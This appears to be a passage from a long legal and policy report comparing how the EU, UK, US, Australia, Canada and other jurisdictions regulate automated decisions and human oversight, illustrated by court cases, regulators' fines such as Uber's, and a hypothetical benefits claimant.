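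The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, OQ could ask only the lender for the logic behind it, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have owed no explanation. A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), addressed what such an explanation must contain. In the UK, the ICO's earlier guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, had already told organisations to find the step that "overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them.

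Austria's regulator applied the judgment in September 2025, after complaints coordinated by the privacy group noyb. A consumer had applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the contract, then rejected the consumer within about a minute. The regulator found that, in between, the supplier's system had obtained a score from the credit agency KSV1870 and rejected the consumer because of it, with no human involvement.

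The regulator found that both companies had made automated decisions, KSV1870 by producing the decisive score and the supplier by acting on it. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, but no exception covered KSV1870, which had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no law authorising the scoring. KSV1870 may no longer calculate such scores from this consumer's data for use in automated decisions unless the consumer agrees. The regulator also found that both companies had told the consumer too little.

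If the benefits office bought Marta's score from a contractor and suspended nearly everyone above the threshold, the contractor might therefore be making decisions about her too, although SCHUFA concerned contracts, not public benefits. The Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. In the KSV1870 case, the score settled the matter with no person involved. A harder case would be a loan officer who spends half an hour reading each file and still follows the score 97 times in 100, because the score is good. That officer passes every element of the regulators' test, but the lender arguably still draws strongly on the score. The reason behind the judgment, that someone should be able to explain the score, also applies to that lender's customers. But if a high rate of agreement were enough, the most accurate systems would be the most likely to count as deciding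 alone.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions came in a case where the Dutch regulator, the AP, found that no person had reviewed the decisions. On 21 August 2026 the AP confirmed that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It passed to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) notes that the AP had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending personal data outside the EU.

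The new fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. Suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The AP found that there was no human intervention in these decisions and that their effect was significant, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. The EDPB says Uber has since stopped the violations.

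Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It added that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

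These points bear on different questions. Uber and the AP disagree about the facts of permanent deactivation. What Uber concedes is also a little unclear. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did, but this may be a loose paraphrase. The brevity of the suspensions bears on whether they significantly affected anyone, and a few days without income is serious for someone who lives on fares. The number of drivers bears on the size of the fine, though the figure of 126 excludes everyone whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The chance to dispute a suspension comes after the driver has lost the income. On the ICO's view of timing, that makes it a safeguard against an automated decision and does not turn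 the decision into a human one.

Uber has appealed, and when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October, no court had given a final ruling. An earlier Dutch judgment suggests that involving staff might not have been enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had taken part in those decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated.

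### Tests outside Europe

American courts addressed the question through the constitutional right to a fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had seen a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and had mentioned Loomis's high risk when sentencing him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not settle whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report must carry written warnings about the program's limits, including that its scores rest on data about groups.

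The Wisconsin court asked whether the sentence could stand without the score. Unlike the European regulators, it did not examine how the judge had reviewed the score. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. This is a weak check because people are poor at telling how much a number has influenced them, even when they are sincere, and a judge who has seen the score can find independent reasons for most sentences. Marta's caseworker could just as easily write "change of address, irregular income" as the reasons for a suspension that the score had prompted.

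California's privacy regulator has written a definition that looks more like the European one. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, so they don't cover a public benefits office.

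An earlier draft of these regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor in it. The regulator dropped those words in 2025 after businesses objected. EU lawmakers had made a similar change a decade earlier, when they removed "or predominantly" from the draft of Article 22.

The idea has returned in employment law. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied *primarily* on software would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 947, signed in September 2026, again distinguishes between relying solely and relying primarily on a system. This distinction is useful because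 an employer can still have duties towards the worker after a manager has signed off on the software's choice.

Australian law starts instead with whether there was a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer who owed tax and interest received a letter from the tax office agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid it. The tax office then demanded more interest and explained that the letter had been a mistake. An officer had typed some details into a program that produced a standard letter, and nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest.

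Two of the three judges in the Federal Court sided with the tax office. They thought a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression with no conclusion behind it, so the tax office had made no binding decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how officials decide, and that people who receive such a letter should be able to rely on it.

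In Europe, the absence of human thought gives the affected person extra protection, but in Australia it meant that Pintarich lost the benefit of the letter. The same reasoning could also hurt someone in Marta's position, because if a suspension that no official thought about is not a decision, a law that lets people challenge "decisions" may not cover it. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official.

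### What the word "support" can remove

Outside Australia, an organisation usually has fewer duties if a person takes the decision. In the UK, someone subject to a significant, solely automated decision has the right under Article 22C to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rights do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Marta would then keep her ordinary appeal and her right to see her data, but the office would not owe her the Article 22C safeguards, even if the caseworker had given the score a lot of weight.

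This makes some sense, because a caseworker who really considers the file already provides much of what the safeguards are for. But the office classifies its own process, and it has a reason to count the decision as human. Most of the employers in the ICO's study had classified theirs wrongly. A claimant can't easily spot the error, because the notice she receives looks the same whether the caseworker spent an hour on her file or a second.

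The EU's AI Act contains a similar opening, at an earlier stage. The Act places stricter duties on systems for listed "high-risk" uses, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits is one of them. Under Article 6(3), however, a system on the list escapes that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

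- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A program that translates Marta's documents or sorts them by type would probably qualify. The software that scores her would not, because a system on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. That rule prevents the most obvious abuse. But the company that supplies the system decides whether it qualifies and has to document that decision, and "preparatory" can be read broadly. A language model that summarises a claimant's file for the caseworker prepares an assessment in the ordinary sense, but if the summary leaves out the letter about the violent partner, it may well determine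 the outcome.

### A duty to check the machine

Public law may help people whom these rules leave out. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that British officials who rely on a recommendation already have a duty to find out whether the system behind it is any good. (This is a different Huq from the one who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.) Samiul Huq accepts that a person took the decision and asks whether that person had a sufficient basis for it.

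The duty comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. The education secretary thought there was too little time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to go ahead with the original plan. By law he could do so only if the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock held that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

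Samiul Huq would apply this to software. When a recommendation materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. For Marta's office, that could mean finding out how often claimants above the threshold had actually been overpaid, and whether anyone had tested the system on people who had recently changed jobs.

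The main difficulty is that courts usually demand little. The authority chooses what to ask and how far to pursue it, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The court won't intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for decisions in which AI plays a significant part, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard can cope, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on that system's reliability. That seems right for an office that has never tested its software. An office with a supplier's report showing good average accuracy would be much harder to challenge, even if the report didn't cover claimants with two employers.

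The duty also falls on the public authority, so a single serious evaluation might cover thousands of decisions. That is more practical than asking each caseworker to investigate the software in 72 seconds, but it doesn't help when a caseworker doesn't read the file. The duty also doesn't apply to private lenders and employers. And Marta would have to bring a claim for judicial review, so she would first need to know that a score had played any part in the suspension.

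## Which decisions may a machine take alone, and which are reserved for people?

Most legal systems allow software to make some decisions alone and reserve others for people, but they use different criteria. Some base the distinction on how much judgment a decision takes, others on how much harm it can do. Some let software approve a request but not refuse it, and some reserve a whole kind of work, such as judging, for the people appointed to do it.

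### Decisions that leave nothing to judge

Since 2017, Germany has let software issue administrative acts, which are an authority's binding decisions in single cases, such as permits or fee notices, without human involvement. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows this only if another legal provision authorises the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear. If a statute says that an office "may" suspend a payment, the office can also let it continue or ask for the money back in instalments. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is leeway in judging whether a case meets a vague condition, such as whether a candidate is suited to a post. Courts review such judgments only to a limited extent.

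By this test, the program that calculates Marta's supplement could run without an official if a statute allowed it. Where the office "may" suspend, a caseworker would have to decide whether to do so, however accurate the risk score was. The rule preserves the legislature's choice to leave that decision to an official's judgment.

In Germany, though, section 35a wouldn't govern Marta's claim, because social benefits have their own procedural rules. Section 31a of the Social Code's tenth book allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it doesn't mention discretion. Tax law has a similar rule. Both are looser than section 35a, which covers general administration, and both apply in fields where offices make enormous numbers of decisions.

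A decision without discretion can still rest on wrong facts. German law therefore requires authorities that automate decisions to consider any relevant facts a person reports that the automated procedure would miss. Tax returns include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should look at. The field is useful and easy to add, but it helps only people who can guess what the software will get wrong. Marta, for example, had no way of knowing that two employers had reported the same wages.

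Finland adopted general rules after its deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration in 2019 for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. Since May 2023, a Finnish authority may automate a matter if it has judged in advance that nothing in such matters needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For instance, a caseworker could decide whether Marta had a good excuse for a late declaration, and the software could then calculate the payment and issue the decision. Section 35a, by contrast, classifies each decision as a whole.

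The Finnish software must apply rules that people have drawn up from the law, so it may not decide a claim using a formula, such as Marta's risk score, that a program learned from old cases. France's Constitutional Council has also barred self-learning systems from deciding alone, for reasons related to explaining decisions. In Finland, a person who receives an automated decision must normally be able to ask for a free review.

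The weak point of both laws is that government bodies can influence which decisions count as discretionary. In Finland, the authority itself judges which matters need individual consideration. In Germany, a ministry that wants to automate a decision can ask the legislature to replace "may suspend" with "must suspend". The decision then meets the legal test for automation, but only because officials can no longer make an exception for Marta.

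### How much harm a decision can do

Canada classifies systems mainly by their effects and pays little attention to discretion. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to most federal departments since 2019. It is an administrative policy of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, not a statute. It covers both systems that make decisions and systems that only assist an official. Before using one, a department must complete and publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. The score places the system at one of four impact levels.

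| Impact level | Likely effects | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software or a person |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software or a person |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

This can produce the opposite result from the German test. Software may settle a minor matter that takes some judgment, such as whether an excuse for a late form is good enough. But a person must make any decision that could ruin someone's life, even if the rule leaves no choice.

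Marta's suspension shows how hard it is to assign a level. It looks like Level II if the office later repays her, but Level III if she has lost her flat by then. The department has to choose one level for all claimants, because levels apply to whole systems. If it bases that level on the typical claimant, it will underestimate the harm to people without savings.

The scoring adds up answers about risk into an impact score and answers about precautions into a mitigation score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its impact score reduced by 15%. Since Level III begins just above half of the maximum impact score, a system slightly over that line can drop to Level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision, because it consulted widely and documented its work. Some of these precautions may prevent mistakes, but they don't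 make a wrong suspension any easier for Marta to undo.

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by the harm they could do. But for most high-risk uses, it requires human oversight of the system and does not reserve the decision for a person.

### Yes from a machine, no from a person

In the United States, doctors often need a health insurer's approval before they treat a patient, and the insurer can refuse if it thinks the treatment is not medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer can still let software approve requests. The sentence of the law that reserves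 findings about medical necessity for professionals would, if read alone, cover approvals too, but it refers to a provision about denials and changes. Texas and Arizona passed laws against automated denials in 2025.

Approvals and refusals are treated differently because mistakes in them harm different people. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient may lose the chance of early treatment. Few patients would want to wait for a person to approve their request. Letting software approve requests also gives reviewers more time for the cases that need it. If software approves 80 of every 100 requests, the same staff can spend five times as long on each of the other 20.

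Because the Californian law includes the word "delay", insurers can't leave the harder requests in a queue until patients give up. But even if the queue moves quickly, the physician knows that the only requests they see are those the software didn't approve. That knowledge can influence the physician much like a recommendation to refuse, even though the software doesn't display one.

In Marta's office, such a rule would let software start or raise the supplement but require a caseworker to reduce or stop it. The rule would suit most benefits, but automatic approvals can still hurt the claimant. If the software overpays Marta for six months, the office may demand the money back. Approvals can also harm other people. When a council has one flat to let, approving one family means refusing another, and if software wrongly approves a gun licence, the neighbours share the risk.

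### Work that belongs to judges and officials

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves decisions for people according to which office makes them. When courts use AI, only a judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling to issue, whether the case concerns a small unpaid bill or a murder. In public administration, AI may only support decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them.

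Read broadly, that would forbid the fully automated acts that Germany allows. But the Italian law uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have written. The restriction would therefore probably not apply to the program that calculates Marta's supplement, but it would apply to the learned formula behind her risk score. In practice, the Italian law may be closer to Finland's than its wording suggests.

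China's Supreme People's Court set out a similar principle for judges in a December 2022 opinion. AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output serves only as a reference, and judges may decline to use AI or stop using it at any time. Yet the same opinion promotes AI at nearly every stage of a case, including sentencing assistance, drafting and warnings when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. A judge who gets such a warning is formally free to ignore it, but may expect to be asked by the court's management to explain the departure. Spain's regulator looks for this sort of pressure on reviewers when it assesses whether human involvement is real.

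Colombia's Constitutional Court applied the principle to a judge who had used AI. The case, T-323 of 2024, began when a mother asked for her autistic child to be exempt from fees for treatment. On appeal, a judge in Cartagena ruled for the child and included several questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. The Constitutional Court held that this had not violated due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the chatbot. It said that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges who use it must disclose that they did and verify the output. It also told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

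Asking about the order of events is sensible, but the answer is hard to check. The reasons in a written judgment appear in a tidy sequence whatever the judge read first. The court largely has to rely on the judge's own account, as with the Wisconsin judge who said that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without the score.

Reserving decisions for people who hold a particular office, such as judges, does not require proof that they are more accurate than software. The rule rests on who has authority to judge and who must answer for the result. Its disadvantage is that it also reserves routine work for them. German courts have for decades used machines to issue payment orders for undisputed debts. A debtor who objects gets ordinary proceedings, and most people would probably not feel that a computer had judged them. A strict rule that only judges may judge would make this procedure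 hard to justify.

### A ban with exceptions, or permission with safeguards

In the EU, national laws like Germany's and Finland's have to fit within Article 22 of the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice called that article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. An organisation therefore needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2).

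The contract exception applies if the decision is *necessary* to enter into or carry out a contract with the person. Under the joint guidelines of 2018, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Their example of a case that may qualify is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically draw up a shortlist by hand.

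A benefits office would normally need the exception for decisions authorised by law, because it has no contract with Marta. That law must itself contain suitable safeguards. Explicit consent is the remaining exception, but it must be freely given, and Marta can hardly refuse when she needs the money. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

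In the UK, since Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation no longer needs an exception to automate most significant decisions. It must provide the safeguards in Article 22C and have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Automating a significant decision based on sensitive data still requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. An organisation also may not automate a significant decision if its legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest". These interests are purposes listed in the statute, such as preventing crime, for which the organisation need not weigh its own interests against the person's. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

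Private companies gain more from this change than British benefits offices, where the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to take decisions under an official's responsibility. The Austrian credit agency KSV1870 lost its case because no exception covered its scoring of the energy customer. A British agency in the same position could argue that it had a legitimate interest in scoring people, and could offer them the safeguards. The customer could ask for a person to review the decision, but could no longer argue that the decision was forbidden.

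The two approaches also differ in who has to act first. Under a prohibition, the organisation must find a justification before it automates a decision, and a regulator can stop it even if nobody has complained. Under the British rule, much depends on the affected person using the safeguards after the decision. This difference shrinks where an EU company can use the contract exception, since its customers also have to ask for a human afterwards. The difference between the two systems therefore depends largely on how widely that exception applies.

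### What would change in Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would widen it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, shows the change and marks the member states' edits to the Commission's text. The Commission would replace the present right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the same three exceptions applies.

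EDRi objected that the Commission's proposed wording moves away from a prohibition. The logical change is small, because a decision outside the three exceptions would still be unlawful. But the wording drops the individual right, and in doubtful cases it would read more like a permission. The larger change is to the contract exception, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have taken it.

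Suppose an online lender has ten loan officers who could read every application within two days. Under the strict reading, the lender would struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's text, having those officers would no longer count against the lender. It is then hard to say what "necessary" excludes, since every lender must decide whether to lend before it can make a loan. Under a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law), the lender should still choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but it would not have to compare those systems with review by its loan officers.

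The member states resisted early. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The April compromise also kept the prohibition, but the Council of the EU's accompanying note described a recital under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The June draft kept that recital and stated explicitly that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent a company from automating.

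A recital can't create an exception by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. The member states therefore kept the form of the prohibition in the article while accepting, in the recital, much of what the Commission wanted for contracts.

AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that a group of states led by Germany had the package removed from the agenda in June to gain more time. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October and agreed a revised text on 21 October. The late changes it describes concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies, so the June approach to Article 22 probably still stands. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German objections it describes were about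 cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

The Parliament is further behind. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the whole package. In early October the camps in the Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Negotiations with the member states have therefore not begun.

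### The dispute over loosening the rule

Supporters of a looser rule can fairly object that, with enough staff, people could decide almost any loan application. A strict reading of the necessity test would therefore rule out instant credit, even for a customer who wants an immediate answer and is happy to ask for human review if refused. Business associations have welcomed the Commission's wording because it would settle how the test should be read. A strict rule also gives companies a reason to employ somebody just to click "confirm" on the software's decisions. A company that admits its software decides and offers an effective appeal may treat people better than one that pretends a person decides.

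On this view, the Council's solution is unsatisfactory too. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council's drafts generally cut the statutory text and expand the recitals, which leaves more power with the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. Under Article 22, for example, a lender that relies on a recital can't be sure that a regulator will read "necessary" the same way, so the amendment may not provide the certainty that was its main purpose.

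The case against the wider exception is that borrowers, employees and drivers rarely get to negotiate whether software will decide about them. Uber's drivers, for example, had contracts with the company whose systems deactivated their accounts. Under the wider exception, a company in Uber's position would have a better argument that automatic deactivation was necessary to perform the contract, though it would still have to inform drivers and let them reach a human. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions, and private companies would most often want to get around it when deciding about people they have contracts with.

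Safeguards that depend on a complaint work only if people know what happened to them, and the same package would affect how they find out. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. The Commission would let a company refuse such a request if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A driver seeking evidence for a lost-income claim could then face an argument about motives before seeing any records. The Council's June draft is narrower because the company would have to demonstrate abusive intent.

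This seems to be the stronger objection. Moving protection from before the decision to after it is defensible if people can easily find out that software made the decision and get it changed. It is much less defensible if legislators do so while making the records harder to obtain. Legislators also have little evidence about the effects. A June note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), acknowledges that the lack of an impact assessment made the proposal harder to examine.

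A narrower amendment could meet much of the demand for speed by borrowing California's distinction between approvals and refusals. A lender could approve loans automatically at any hour, but a loan officer would read refusals before they went out. The drafts of Article 22 do not make this distinction. Lenders might not welcome the amendment, because reading refusals is a large part of the work they hoped to save.

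## How is human oversight arranged, from design to appeal?

An office that wants people to oversee its software has to decide who checks what, and when. Marta's office could have people check at four points. Managers could examine the software before anyone relies on it, a caseworker could review each recommendation, an analyst could look at the results of thousands of decisions together, and an official could reopen a single case after a complaint. Each of them sees different things, so one may easily notice a mistake that another could not.

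### Before anyone relies on the system

The head of the office, its lawyers and the supplier act first, and they can change almost everything. They choose the records, set the threshold, decide what happens to a claimant above it, and can still reject the software. They see test results and the supplier's documents, but no claimants. Marta's problem would be easy to catch at this stage if someone ran the software on old files of people who had changed jobs and compared the wages it counted with their payslips.

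Oversight at this stage fails if the people who understand the risks can't change the plan. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes such a case in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades to fit their schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded by asking for non-disclosure agreements. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

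Managers may also approve weak software because they expect caseworkers to catch its mistakes. The office would have to test caseworkers and the software together, at a normal working pace, to find out whether caseworkers can catch them. Green would require agencies to produce this evidence before they rely on human oversight.

### In each decision

The caseworker sees one file at a time, with a score and the documents shown on screen, and can confirm or override the recommendation. People usually describe this role by its relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result. A human *in the loop* takes part in every decision, while a human *on the loop* watches a system that decides by itself and steps in when necessary. Some people use *over the loop* to mean the same as "on the loop", and others use it for the managers who decide what the system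 may do, a role also called "human in command".

These labels are loose enough to cause confusion. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that "in the loop" can describe both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking instead whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it wouldn't, the person's involvement is *constitutive*. If it would, but the person can prevent or change the result, the involvement is *corrective*.

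Marta's supplement continues until a caseworker signs the suspension. If the office instead lets recommendations take effect after five working days, the caseworker has to step in within that time to stop the suspension. An influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements at neighbouring levels, five and six, which suggests that the second is only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind. For Marta that is clearly right, because she now loses the supplement if the caseworker is off sick for a week.

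They also divide corrective involvement by its timing. A caseworker who can stop Marta's suspension within the five days is a *synchronous* overseer, even if doing so takes four days, because the suspension has not yet taken effect. An analyst who studies last month's suspensions and raises the threshold is *asynchronous*, and helps next month's claimants but not Marta. A manager who rules in advance that the software may never suspend families with small children is *anticipatory*. When a system acts very fast, anticipatory rules may be the only option.

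Requiring a person to approve every decision is not necessarily better than giving someone the power to intervene, because a person who approves files without reading them oversees nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for a corrective role whose holder is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. They think Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight, may therefore protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording covers only whether a person took part. Their reading fits the wording of Article 22, but regulators' tests of meaningful involvement already require much more than clicking to approve.

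The same caseworker often has to both get through the suspensions and notice when the software goes wrong, and anyone with a daily target has a reason to neglect the second task. If the office can't afford a separate overseer for each decision, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at a higher level and showing caseworkers where their judgments differ from an outside benchmark. They also warn that independence can erode. A caseworker who has spent years learning from the software's scores what a suspicious claimant looks like may still override some scores, but no longer has an independent view of risk.

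### How much a reviewer's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies oversight arrangements by how a person's input can affect the result. The scheme is based on the *oracle machine*, an imaginary computer from computability theory that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and halting the machine does not count as a result.

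This gives three arrangements, which in Marta's office would look like this:

| Arrangement | Real questions | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The caseworker can let the suspension go ahead or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The caseworker chooses between a suspension, a smaller payment and a phone call, and the choice is final |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | The program asks whether two wage records describe the same job, recalculates, asks about the second address, and so on |

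Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. Each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so the person faces several small black boxes instead of one large one. But after 20 exchanges, it is hard to tell whether the program or the person caused a wrong result. They say this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable. That seems too strong for software like the program used in Marta's case. If the office records every question and answer, it can change one answer and rerun the calculation to see whether she would still have lost her payment, at least when the change doesn't prompt new questions.

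The word "trivial" also fits Marta's case badly. When the caseworker stops the suspension, the computation ends without a result, but Marta gets paid, which is the only result she cares about. The paper does accept that the power to stop a machine can be crucial for safety. The mathematics also doesn't determine which arrangement people can work with. A caseworker could answer twenty yes-or-no questions but could never make the equivalent single choice from a list of more than a million options.

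### What makes an overseer effective

However the office arranges the work, it needs people who can do it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has four things:

- *causal power*: the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
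- *epistemic access*: enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it
- *self-control*: the ability to choose any available action and carry it through
- *fitting intentions*: the wish to reduce risks, with due regard for everyone's interests

If the computer system discards a caseworker's overrides overnight, the caseworker has no causal power, only what the paper calls a pseudo-option. Exhaustion or monotony can take away self-control. A caseworker who distrusts people who move house often could have power, knowledge and self-control and use all three to make Marta's situation worse.

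On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. So the office can't fairly blame a caseworker who lacked any of them. This is another form of Elish's point about crumple zones. People in this position seem to sense that they lack these things. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had been given no meaningful choice felt that they had known less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

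The conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, which Sterz and colleagues say is deliberate because the amount varies with the job. The conditions are more useful for finding what is missing. For example, if an office responds to a scandal by making caseworkers file a report after every override, they may become more attentive, but they also have a reason to let a doubtful suspension through.

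Reviewers can easily lose motivation. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check two sets of 41 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they worked out where the AI was weak or concentrated on borderline cases. But under the ICO's test, a caseworker who concentrates on borderline files leaves the software to decide all the others, so an office that wants every decision to count as human has to make its reviewers check every file, which many of these participants found frustrating.

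### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The Supervisor's report adopts the four conditions and lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it describes as mistaken. The Supervisor's technology staff wrote the report, and it does not state the Supervisor's official policy. Two of the assumptions are about the technology: that a system will encounter only situations its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Marta's two conflicting wage records, for example, should go to a caseworker, but the software will pass them on only if somebody built it to do so.

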